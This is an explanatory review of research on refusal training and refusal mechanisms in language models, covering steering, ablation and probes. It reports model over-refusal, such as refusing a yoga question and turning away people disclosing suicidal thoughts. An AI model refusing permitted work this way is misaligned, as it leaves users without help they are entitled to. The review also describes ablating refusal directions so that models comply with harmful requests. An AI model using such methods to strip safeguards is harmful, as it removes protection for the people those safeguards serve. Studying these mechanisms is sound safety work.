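# Can refusal training be made specific to particular hazards?

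## What is refusal training, and what would make it specific to a hazard?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict huge quantities of existing writing. That writing includes virology papers, chemistry manuals and propaganda, so a pretrained model has knowledge that could help someone do harm. Refusal training is a later stage in which the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests while still answering others.

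Hazard-specific refusal means refusing requests that pose a given danger, such as requests for help making a pathogen more harmful, but not harmless requests on the same subject or on others. Developers cannot specify danger to a model directly, so they train it using labelled requests, comparisons between replies, and written rules. It is an open question whether this training gives the model a mechanism tied to danger or a general one that suppresses whatever subject the labels pick out.

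### How developers train a model to refuse

In the simplest method of refusal training, the developer pairs each request with the reply it should get and adjusts the model to make that reply more probable. A request for a nerve agent is paired with a refusal, and a request for a bread recipe with a recipe. The model can write the refusals itself. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to refuse to each harmful request, recorded the model's reply, and kept it only if a separate classifier confirmed it was a refusal. One attempt per request left 19.88% of the requests without a usable refusal, and repeated attempts with stronger instructions cut that to 0.20%. For harmless requests, they trained the model differently, penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour.

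In preference training, a model produces several replies to one request, and people, or another model following instructions, mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those judgements as a numerical reward, and the developer trains the first model to produce replies that score higher. The model becomes more likely to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions if the judges prefer a refusal to a fluent set of instructions, and more likely to explain vaccine storage if they mark down a refusal to do so.

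A third method trains on the text of a policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticises earlier methods for using written rules only to produce labels, which left the model to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI instead gives the model the relevant policy along with a request, and the model reasons about the policy before answering. OpenAI then deletes the policy text and trains the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model that has access to the policy. *STAR-1* (2025) applied the same idea to eight categories of harm, writing a policy for each and matching 41,000 instructions to them. Anthropic has its Claude models generate both replies and rankings of replies in line with a published constitution.

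Some newer training drops the plain choice between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

In an invented example, a full answer to a dangerous request might score h = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) would get 0.1, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative (h = 0.6, s = 1) would get 0.6. The policy for that category of request determines *s*.

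Whichever method a developer uses, a person decides what the model should refuse, by choosing which examples end in a refusal, instructing the judges, or writing the policy. Automation moves that decision earlier. In OpenAI's pipeline, for example, people write the rules it starts from but don't need to write the replies.

The rules cover very different kinds of wrong. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) prohibits steps for making biological weapons, political messages that exploit the traits of a particular group, and the full lyrics of songs in copyright. All three prohibitions have the highest level of authority, so neither users nor outside developers can override them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such choices as value-laden and says that a more intelligent model would not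 settle them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) ties refusal more closely to the size of the harm, though this still relies on people's judgement about danger. Anthropic wants Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message, and to decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

### Coverage, cue and method

Suppose a company offers laboratories a biology model. One user asks it which part of a virus would make a good vaccine target, another asks how to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily, and a third asks who is standing in next month's election. The company wants the model to refuse the second request and answer the other two. People who call such a model "specific" may be referring to its coverage, its cue or its method.

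Coverage means which requests the model refuses. A tester checks it by sending many requests of each kind and counting the refusals. The most informative requests are boundary pairs, in which two requests on the same subject differ only in what they ask for, and the model should refuse one and answer the other. The vaccine and enhancement questions are close to such a pair. The election question is much easier and mainly shows whether refusal has spread to unrelated subjects.

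The cue is whatever in a request sets off the refusal. It might be the danger of the answer, but it might equally be a hostile tone, or the word "virus" near the word "spreads", if those happened to mark the refused examples in training. Each of these cues could produce the right behaviour on all three requests, and the difference would appear only when someone phrased the enhancement question differently. For example, Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The model answered fully when the request was worded like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was a little more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

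Whether the method is specific to a hazard depends on whether the same training procedure would work equally well for other topics. One way to test this is to keep the procedure but swap the labels, so that the model is trained to refuse the election question and answer the enhancement question. If training works just as well, the method is content-neutral, meaning that it suppresses whatever the labels mark for refusal. A hazard-specific method would train the model to refuse the enhancement question but would fail, or do much worse, with the election question.

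A model can therefore have good coverage even if its training method is content-neutral. Coverage describes one trained model, but whether the method is content-neutral depends on what other models the same procedure would produce. López-Ávila and colleagues, for example, took a recipe that other researchers had built for general harms and applied it to political persuasion. Nothing in the training signal refers to danger. Each request is labelled "harmful" or "benign", and the label alone decides which signal applies. With boundary pairs added to the training data, the model achieved respectable coverage, refusing 87.72% of new manipulative requests and only 4.16% of their harmless counterparts. The same pipeline also produced a dataset about religion, but they didn't train a model on it.

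Political manipulation is arguably a harm too, so that example may only show that the same recipe works for another harm. The open model Tulu 3 offers a better test, because its developers published their refusal data. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) count 36 topics in that data. Some are dangerous, and others, such as questions about the model's personal preferences, are harmless. Their automated search of the trained model for topics it refuses found all 16 topics in the harm-related categories and 7 of the 11 topics that treat the model as if it were human. The search may have missed the other four. So ordinary training can teach a model to refuse harmless topics as well as dangerous ones, though these counts are too coarse to show that it works equally well for both.

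### Counting refusals

Two rates describe coverage. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Both are needed because a model can reach a refusal rate of 100% by refusing everything, or an over-refusal rate of zero by answering everything.

Real models come close to both extremes. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of a set of safe questions, including where to buy a can of coke. A model from the French company Mistral fully refused only 0.8% of them, but it also complied with more of the test's unsafe requests than any other model. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a version of their political model without harmless examples, its unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from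 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 2% to 74%.

How much over-refusal matters also depends on what share of requests are dangerous. If one request in 1,000 to the biology model is dangerous, and the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones, then out of a million requests it would refuse 900 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones.

Deciding what counts as a refusal is also difficult. Some replies decline and then answer anyway, and Röttger and colleagues class these separately as partial refusals. Other replies withhold the dangerous details but help with the rest, so Yuan and colleagues grade safety and helpfulness separately rather than relying on a count of refusals.

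Several tests and tools recur in this research:

- XSTest contains 250 safe questions whose wording resembles that of dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe contrasts ("kill a person" beside "kill a Python process").
- *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tests refusal across finely divided topics and varied phrasings, as López-Ávila and colleagues describe it.
- CoCoNot extends beyond safety to requests that a model should not simply comply with because they are incomplete, unanswerable or outside its abilities.
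- WildGuard is an open classifier that judges whether a request is harmful and whether a reply is a refusal.
- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It does not measure refusal.

### Directions inside a model

Researchers learn little about the cue that triggers a refusal by counting replies, so they look inside the model. At each layer and each position in a text, the model represents what it has processed as a long list of numbers called an activation. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

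Say that two refused requests have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two answered requests have (0, −2) and (2, 0). The refused requests average (5, 2) and the answered ones (1, −1). The difference in means is the first average minus the second:

(5, 2) − (1, −1) = (4, 3)

Dividing this arrow by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction, (0.8, 0.6). We find how far a request lies along this direction by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The refused request at (6, 3) scores 6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 6.6, and the answered request at (2, 0) scores 1.6.

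The calculation picks up anything that differs between the two groups. If every refused request concerned viruses and every answered one concerned elections, the refusal direction would point partly towards biology. It can also be confused with the harm direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones whether or not the model refuses them. If a model refused every harmful request and no others, the two directions would be identical because both would be calculated from the same two groups. Researchers can distinguish them only by using the model's mistakes, which are harmful requests it answers and harmless ones it refuses. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, test their interventions on equal numbers of both kinds of mistake and both kinds of correct reply.

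The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If refused election requests averaged (1, 4), their difference from the answered requests would be (0, 5). Its cosine similarity with (4, 3) is (0 × 4 + 5 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.6, so the two kinds of refusal would overlap considerably but not completely.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Let (2, 0) be the vaccine question. Adding five units of the refusal direction moves it to (6, 3), the same point as the refused request, and a real model steered like this tends to refuse harmless questions. Ablation removes a direction from the activations. Subtracting 6.6 units from the refused request at (6, 3) leaves (0.72, −0.96), which scores zero. Subtracting 1.6 units from the vaccine question leaves the same point, so no later part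 of the toy model could treat the two requests differently.

If refusals stop after an ablation, they depended on what the researcher removed, and if some persist, other components support them. Steering is weaker evidence of how a model normally refuses, because it can cause refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use. Earlier research found that a single direction has a great deal of control over refusal, a result that Joad and colleagues set out to qualify.

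An average can combine several things into one direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It is trained to rebuild each activation from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time, and each feature has its own direction. In the toy example, one feature might point along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). The vaccine question at (2, 0) uses only the first, with strength 2. The refused request at (6, 3) uses both, each with strength 3.75. Labeling these features "biology" and "harm" would be a guess based on these examples.

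People, or other language models, infer each feature's name from the texts that activate it. To find features connected with refusal, Joad and colleagues compare how often each one is active on harmful requests that the model refuses and on harmless requests that it answers. A feature active on 90% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.8. Researchers cannot tell from this score what the feature responds to. Several of the features that Joad and colleagues found seemed to concern harm when the examples came from SORRY-Bench, but the model's own limitations when the examples came from CoCoNot.

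## Does a model have one general refusal mechanism or one for each kind of request?

In the open models that researchers have examined, refusals of dangerous requests mostly share a mechanism, while refusals of requests that the model cannot answer are partly separate. If a chatbot had separate mechanisms for refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent and refusing to write a libellous article, a researcher could disable one and leave the other working. With a shared mechanism, other parts of the model would trigger refusal whenever they detected something that training marked for refusal, so a developer who wanted hazard-specific refusal would have to make the trigger specific.

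### The single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argued for one shared mechanism in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In each model, they took the difference in means between 128 harmful instructions, drawn from four public datasets, and 128 harmless ones. Doing this at every layer and at several positions just before the reply gave them many candidate directions. They kept the candidate that, on separate examples, best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else.

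The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but complied with many of them when the direction was removed. For example, Llama 3 8B wrote a defamatory article about a US president using heroin, which it had previously declined to do. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions that they would normally follow. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B said it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

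The direction seemed to control refusal regardless of subject. Subtracting it from the model's activations stopped refusals across a mixed set of harms, and adding it made the model refuse a request about yoga, citing an invented danger. A direction specific to weapons or defamation, for example, should not have had these effects.

However, Arditi and colleagues pooled all their harmful instructions before averaging, so anything specific to one kind of harm would mostly have cancelled out. They also compared only harmful instructions with harmless ones, so their direction may partly be the harm direction. The direction also did not account for every refusal. After they permanently edited it out of Llama 2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of a set of harmful requests, but with only 22.6% when its standing safety instructions were present. Qwen 7B, edited in the same way, complied with over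 70% with or without its standing instructions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, instead of pooling them, in three open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six of the kinds concern danger or policy: general harms, a second set of safety cases from CoCoNot, hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice that the model is not qualified to give. Four concern requests that a model cannot properly answer because they treat it as human, need abilities it lacks, leave out necessary information or have no determinate answer. The last kind comes from XSTest. They calculated each direction from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

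About a third of the pairs of directions in Gemma had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, the range that Joad and colleagues call typical, and some were close to zero. Sampling noise cannot explain these low similarities, because repeated samples of the same kind of refusal gave directions with similarities above 0.95. But hate speech and crimes had a similarity of 0.92, and among five of the six danger and policy kinds, all similarities were at least 0.73. General harms and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Gemma's directions therefore differ much more between requests it should not answer and requests it cannot answer than between one danger and another.

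None of the 11 kinds is a single hazard such as biological weapons. The crime category, for example, combines 19 narrower ones. A direction specific to biology could therefore exist without appearing in these averages.

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction, using the same 200 requests. At the highest steering strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The hate-speech direction made it refuse every harmless request, although those requests had nothing to do with hate speech. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a much weaker effect on both.

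At that strength, though, the directions had hardly any room to differ. At less than a third of that strength, over-refusal in Gemma ranged from 38% for several of the "cannot answer" directions to 82% for the professional advice direction. So Joad and colleagues' description of refusal as a single control knob fits strong steering better than moderate steering.

The wording of the refusals did differ at high strength. Asked "How can I steal money from an old lady?", the model steered with the direction for incomplete requests replied that it did not understand. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it replied that it was an AI and could not steal. With the direction for professional advice, it condemned the theft on moral grounds and then said it was not a lawyer. In Gemma, all the refusals produced by the general-harm direction cited safety or ethics, and all those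 produced by the direction for unsupported requests cited the model's limitations. The wording matched the type of request less closely in Llama, where even the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

One possible explanation is that different kinds of refusal share many sparse autoencoder features. At each of three layers in Gemma, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how closely their activity was linked to refusal, and took the top 1,000 for each kind of refusal. They report that between 878 and 893 features appear in all 11 lists. That can't be right, because by their own counts some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features, and the group common to all 11 can't be larger than the overlap between any two. The shared group is still large, but a list of 1,000 is long when only a few features are active at once, and many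 of those near the bottom may barely distinguish refused from answered requests.

Some features outside the core appear for only one or a few kinds of refusal. Their labels include ridicule and harassment, requests to transcribe audio, and demands for exact predictions about the future. On this account, every kind of refusal combines the same core with a few features that affect its style or relate to its domain.

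### Removing one kind of refusal

Ablation tests for separate mechanisms better than steering does. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time and counted how many requests across all 11 categories the model stopped refusing. Removing a single category's direction usually had little effect. In Gemma, removing the hate-speech direction stopped 0.4% of refusals, and removing the crimes direction stopped 14.1%.

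Part of the difference between steering and ablation is arithmetic. Suppose that refusal depends on one shared direction, and that the direction for some category has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Adding ten units of the category's direction adds 10 × 0.6 = 6 units of the shared one, so adding enough of almost any related direction will cause a refusal. But ablating the category's direction removes only 0.6² = 36% of an activation that lies along the shared direction. The remaining 64% may be enough for the model to keep refusing.

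In their main text, Joad and colleagues contrast these weak results with the effect of removing a direction built from all 11 kinds together. They report that this stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. They conclude that different refusals share a substantial common component.

The detailed results in their appendix show that those three numbers did not come from the method described in the main text, which took equal numbers of requests of every kind. The figure for Qwen comes from a direction built only from WildGuardMix, the dataset of general harms that accompanies the WildGuard classifier. The other two come from the best of five attempts with a selective mixture, which used short questions that the model had refused bluntly. The averages with equal numbers of each kind were far lower.

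| Requests used to build the direction | Refusals stopped in Qwen (%) | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| General harms from WildGuardMix | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| General harms from WildGuardMix, curated | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Equal numbers of all 11 kinds (average of five) | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
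| Short, bluntly refused questions of all kinds (average of five) | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |

The directions in the two WildGuardMix rows come from the same collection of general harms but differ in how Joad and colleagues selected the examples. One stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and the other stopped 75.8%. The choice of examples evidently mattered at least as much as the kind of refusal, so the low figures for hate speech and incomplete requests are weak evidence that those refusals have their own mechanisms. The results still support a shared component, because one well-chosen direction stopped most refusals in all three models, though its effect did not depend on mixing the kinds of refusal together.

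Ablation affected some kinds of refusal more than others. In a separate test, Joad and colleagues removed a single direction derived from safety refusals and tested each kind of refusal on its own set of requests, all of which Gemma had originally refused. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of requests in the four "cannot answer" kinds, but no more than 15% in any other kind. The pattern was less regular in Llama and Qwen. Removing the curated direction for general harms gave a similar result on the mixed set of requests. In Gemma, this stopped 95.7% of refusals in the danger and policy group and 25.0% of those in the "cannot answer" group. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92.4% and 75.7%) and smaller still in Llama (64.5% and 53.3%). These uneven effects are the study's best sign of separate mechanisms, and the division is again between refusals based on danger and those based on inability.

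Some refusals may survive an ablation only because the model has backup features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied two models in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They found many refusal features in one small model that respond to several types of harm. In both models, they also found features that stay inactive until a researcher removes earlier features, and then help sustain the refusal.

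### The reason for refusing and the topic

Directions calculated from different sets of requests may differ just because the requests are about different things. Joad and colleagues checked this by having a language model label the subject of every request without showing it the request's kind of refusal. After they grouped the labels into 18 subjects, politics and law appeared in all 11 kinds of refusal, and technology and health each appeared in ten. The largest subject, violence and weapons, made up 12% of the requests. Since every kind of refusal covers many subjects, subject alone cannot explain the differences between the directions.

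Joad and colleagues also tried to change the reason for refusing while keeping the topic fixed. They had a language model rewrite the 32 requests used to build a direction so that they stayed on the same subjects but called for a different kind of refusal. For example, a dangerous request would become one that a model lacked the ability to fulfil. They then rebuilt the direction from the rewritten requests, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful requests, and counted how many refusals gave the new reason.

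Rewriting dangerous requests as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing those limits from 6 to 26. Gemma had previously objected to a question about human taxidermy because the practice was illegal, but after steering with the rebuilt direction, it explained that an AI cannot perform physical actions. The other rewritings had smaller effects. Three towards danger raised the number of safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two of those away from danger had no measurable effect.

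According to the appendix, the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, and the evidence mostly supports this. But "reason" here means a broad category such as safety, inability or lack of information, not the particular danger, so the finding doesn't support the idea that a model has one direction for viruses and another for explosives. The rewriting test also measured the explanation given in a refusal, and Gemma kept refusing in almost every case.

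### Lack of knowledge and lack of permission

The division between danger and inability also appears in an experiment with tighter controls. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses requests written in matched sets of four. In one set, each request is about how to find a phone number. The model should refuse to give a fictional character's number because it doesn't exist, and the number of a woman in the user's apartment building because of her privacy. It should answer the requests about the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

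They tested three open models and a further-trained version of each. They kept only the 213 sets in which all six models refused the first two requests and answered the others, so the results cover only clear cases. For each model, they calculated one direction from the knowledge refusals and their harmless counterparts, and another from the safety refusals and theirs. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the models.

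Son and colleagues then split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a part common to both and a distinctive part. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the distinctive part had a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine similarity between the two directions. For a similarity of 0.75, the common part must have a length of √((1 + 0.75) / 2) ≈ 0.94.

These similarities are higher than most of those that Joad and colleagues found between danger and inability, but the two studies are compatible. For the Gemma model that both studies included, Son and colleagues found a similarity of 0.71, which is within the range of 0.13 to 0.72 that Joad and colleagues found for the corresponding pairs. Son and colleagues' scores may be higher because they matched the subject and wording within each set, which removes differences unrelated to refusal, and because they reported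 the layer with the greatest similarity.

However, Son and colleagues found a difference between the two kinds of refusal. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their harmless counterparts was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The same imbalance appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and in a separate set of 125 matched examples based on XSTest.

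Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared mechanism. Another possible explanation is that the knowledge probes learned to detect invented names, since many of the knowledge questions mention people or things that don't exist. Detecting invented names would not help with a request for a real neighbour's phone number. The knowledge probes were about 95% accurate on their own kind of request, compared with 82% to 86% for the safety probes, which supports this explanation.

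They also found that the directions for the two kinds of refusal became similar in the first half of the network, and that the signal distinguishing them grew sharply only near the end. In one model's final layer, the part common to both directions made words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "sure" less likely. The difference between the directions separated words about legality and privacy from words about what is currently available. They call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that refusal is determined before the grounds for it. This fits the steering results of Joad and colleagues, which changed the wording of refusals but did not stop them.

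### Kinds of request left out of the examples

If refusal is general, something learned from one set of requests should carry over to another. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this with a probe for harm in Falcon-Mamba, a model that processes text through a running internal state instead of the attention mechanism found in most language models. They trained the probe on seven of XSTest's categories and tested it on the eighth, leaving out each category in turn.

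The probe's average AUROC over the eight categories was 0.95, and its lowest was 0.78. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This result has limited relevance to particular hazards because XSTest sorts its questions by what makes the safe ones look dangerous, such as a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, rather than by hazard. A probe that works on a category it wasn't trained on can handle a new source of confusion, but its training data may have included the same dangers. The probe also detects harm rather than refusal, and a model can detect harm without refusing.

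Bosco and Srinivasan have stronger evidence that a general mechanism underlies refusal. They took the refusal direction from Llama, rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations, and removed it from Falcon-Mamba. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, compared with 41.5% after removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction and 9.0% after removing a random one. Refusal therefore works in much the same way in two models that have different designs and were trained separately.

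In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) built a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless requests, excluding everything about suicide and self-harm. They then tested whether it could predict which posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm a model would refuse. Refusing to engage with such a post can itself be harmful, since the writer usually wants support rather than instructions.

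The direction predicted refusals well in the two models that refused most often. For explicit refusals, the AUROC across three collections of posts was between 0.73 and 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and between 0.88 and 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. The other four models refused so rarely that Goel and colleagues could seldom test them. In Gemma 3 27B, the direction predicted refusals well on the one collection with enough cases. In gpt-oss-20b, it did well on one collection (0.83) but no better than chance on another (0.49), with only about 20 refusals in each.

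Ablation showed that the refusals depended on the direction. Goel and colleagues tested this on sets of posts that included everything the model had originally refused. Removing the direction cut refusals of every type in Llama from 30–39% to under 1%. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals fell from 20–31% to under 1%, but many softer deflections remained, such as sending the person elsewhere without discussing what they had written. On the Reddit posts, total refusals in Phi-4-mini fell only from 35.3% to 18.6%. Removing a random direction had much smaller effects in both models.

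This is the clearest evidence in these studies that refusals in one subject can use a mechanism identified entirely from others. It also shows a drawback of a shared mechanism, since the one that helps a model decline harmful requests also made it turn away people in distress. But when the mechanism was disabled, the share of Phi-4-mini's replies on the Reddit posts with at least one flagged problem, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information, rose from 44.7% to 71.4%.

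Written instructions worked much better. When the prompt included both a label for the post and a protocol developed with clinicians, Phi-4-mini's refusals across the full Reddit collection fell from 21.5% to 0.7%, and replies with a flagged problem fell from 49.3% to 3.0%. The instructions worked partly by moving Phi-4-mini's activations along the shared direction, away from refusal. When Goel and colleagues reversed that movement, some refusals returned. The same reversal did not bring refusals back in Llama. At least in Phi-4-mini, then, information in the prompt could reduce refusals for one kind of conversation even though the refusal mechanism was general.

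### Which findings conflict

The directions can be distinct even though steering along them has uniform effects. Cosine similarity measures how closely two averaged directions align, while steering tests whether a push along one of them can cause refusal. Different directions can all cause refusal if they overlap with a shared mechanism.

The ablation results conflict. Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals with a direction built from pooled harms, and so did Goel and colleagues, whose ablation reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of general harmful requests from 87% to 2%. Joad and colleagues removed the ordinary direction for general harms from the closely related Llama 3 8B and stopped only 14.1% of refusals. The curated direction stopped 60.5% in the same model, which suggests that the weak result came from how they constructed the ordinary direction. The evidence for a shared mechanism behind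 refusals of dangerous requests is therefore stronger than the single-category ablations imply.

Researchers also disagree about whether that mechanism is a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that several independent directions can mediate refusal, forming what they call concept cones, according to the summary by Joad and colleagues. Bosco and Srinivasan found that one direction was not enough against attacks that ask the model to play a character, and needed two. But several directions would not make refusal specific to a hazard, because each could mediate refusals on every subject. To show that refusals on one subject have their own mechanism, researchers would have to disable those refusals and leave the rest intact, as some have tried to do with political refusals.

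Most of this evidence comes from small models. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the later interventions used models with about 9 billion or fewer. Larger models may have room for more separate mechanisms. All the models were open-weight because the tests require access to a model's activations, so the evidence doesn't cover the closed models that most people use. The developers had also trained these models to refuse many kinds of requests, and none of the studies compared them with a model trained to refuse only requests about a single hazard.

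## Does refusal respond to danger or to the wording of a request?

Refusals of dangerous requests mostly share a mechanism, so how specific they are depends on what triggers it. When a model refuses to explain how to shoot someone, it may be responding to the danger or just to the word "shoot". In the open models researchers have examined, refusal responds to both harm and wording, and the balance depends on the model and its training examples.

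### Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers had often used the refusal direction to measure how strongly a model represented a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models represent harm separately from refusal. Chat templates add a few fixed markers after the user's last word, and the team first observed that removing these markers could make a model stop refusing a request it had refused before. This suggested that refusal forms at the markers, after the model has processed the request.

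Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activations at two positions, the end of the request and the last marker before the reply. At each position, they grouped activations for harmful requests that the model refused into one cluster and those for harmless requests that it answered into another. They then checked which cluster was closer to each of the model's mistakes (harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused).

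At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it mistakenly refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last marker, these mistakes were grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so a harmful request that it answered was closer to the harmless requests that it answered.

A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse. If a biology model refuses a vaccine question that it already represents as harmless, teaching it more about which questions are dangerous may not help, because the fault is in the link between its representation of harm and its refusal.

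The clusters alone don't prove this, because the model might reassess the request at the markers, and a harmful request that it answers might look harmless to it by then. Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering. They calculated the harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the last marker, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different replies.

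They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was supposed to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the model was already answering "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. A request about making a bomb is more informative. When asked whether this request could cause harm, the model correctly answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No". This fits the conclusion of Zhao and colleagues that the refusal direction directly triggers words of refusal, while the harm direction changes how the model assesses the request.

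A later replication had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's replies by adding a harm direction. The same method at first reversed 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies, but it reversed none when Reblitz-Richardson matched the steering strength to that of a random direction. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen than for this version of Llama.

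Zhao and colleagues also found that retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal. They used that signal to build Latent Guard, a classifier that judges a request by the model's activation at the end of the request instead of by the model's reply. On harmful requests worded to persuade Qwen2 to comply, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

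### Different harms and different words

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This may be the paper's most useful finding for hazard-specific refusal. It suggests that a model has information about the kind of danger by the end of the request, but that much of this information is missing from the refusal signal. If so, a developer would only need to connect refusal to the distinction the model already makes between hazards such as biological weapons and fraud.

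*Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) divides harm more finely, training a separate probe for each of 55 subcategories. The probes were highly accurate at almost every layer. But each was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary instructions, so it could succeed by detecting words that ordinary instructions rarely contain, without having to tell one harm from another.

Maruyama and Pace measured how much difference such words can make. They studied seven kinds of harm in 39 published versions of Olmo 3 7B, saved throughout its training. For each kind, they calculated a harm direction and used it to separate new harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing.

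The harmful prompts used for testing shared many words with those used to calculate the harm direction. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning, scores from early in training fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the reworded prompts rose during training and were high in the finished model. The finished model therefore seems to represent harm and not just vocabulary, but a harm direction calculated from ordinary datasets will usually reflect both.

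The directions for different harms never merged. Those for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons stayed fairly close together, while the one for privacy stayed further away. But this broad pattern was already present at the start of training, so some of it probably comes from vocabulary.

### What the refusal decision depends on

Zhao and colleagues showed that a model can represent harm without refusing, but this leaves open how much a refusal depends on harm when the model does refuse. Reblitz-Richardson studied this question mainly in Olmo 3 7B, tracing first the model's moral knowledge, then its refusal direction, and finally the connection between them.

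In the first step, Reblitz-Richardson calculated three directions by comparing moral with neutral text from three datasets. In a typical pair, the moral text describes someone returning extra change that a cashier handed over by mistake, and the neutral text describes someone counting the change before leaving. All combinations of the three directions make up what Reblitz-Richardson calls the moral subspace.

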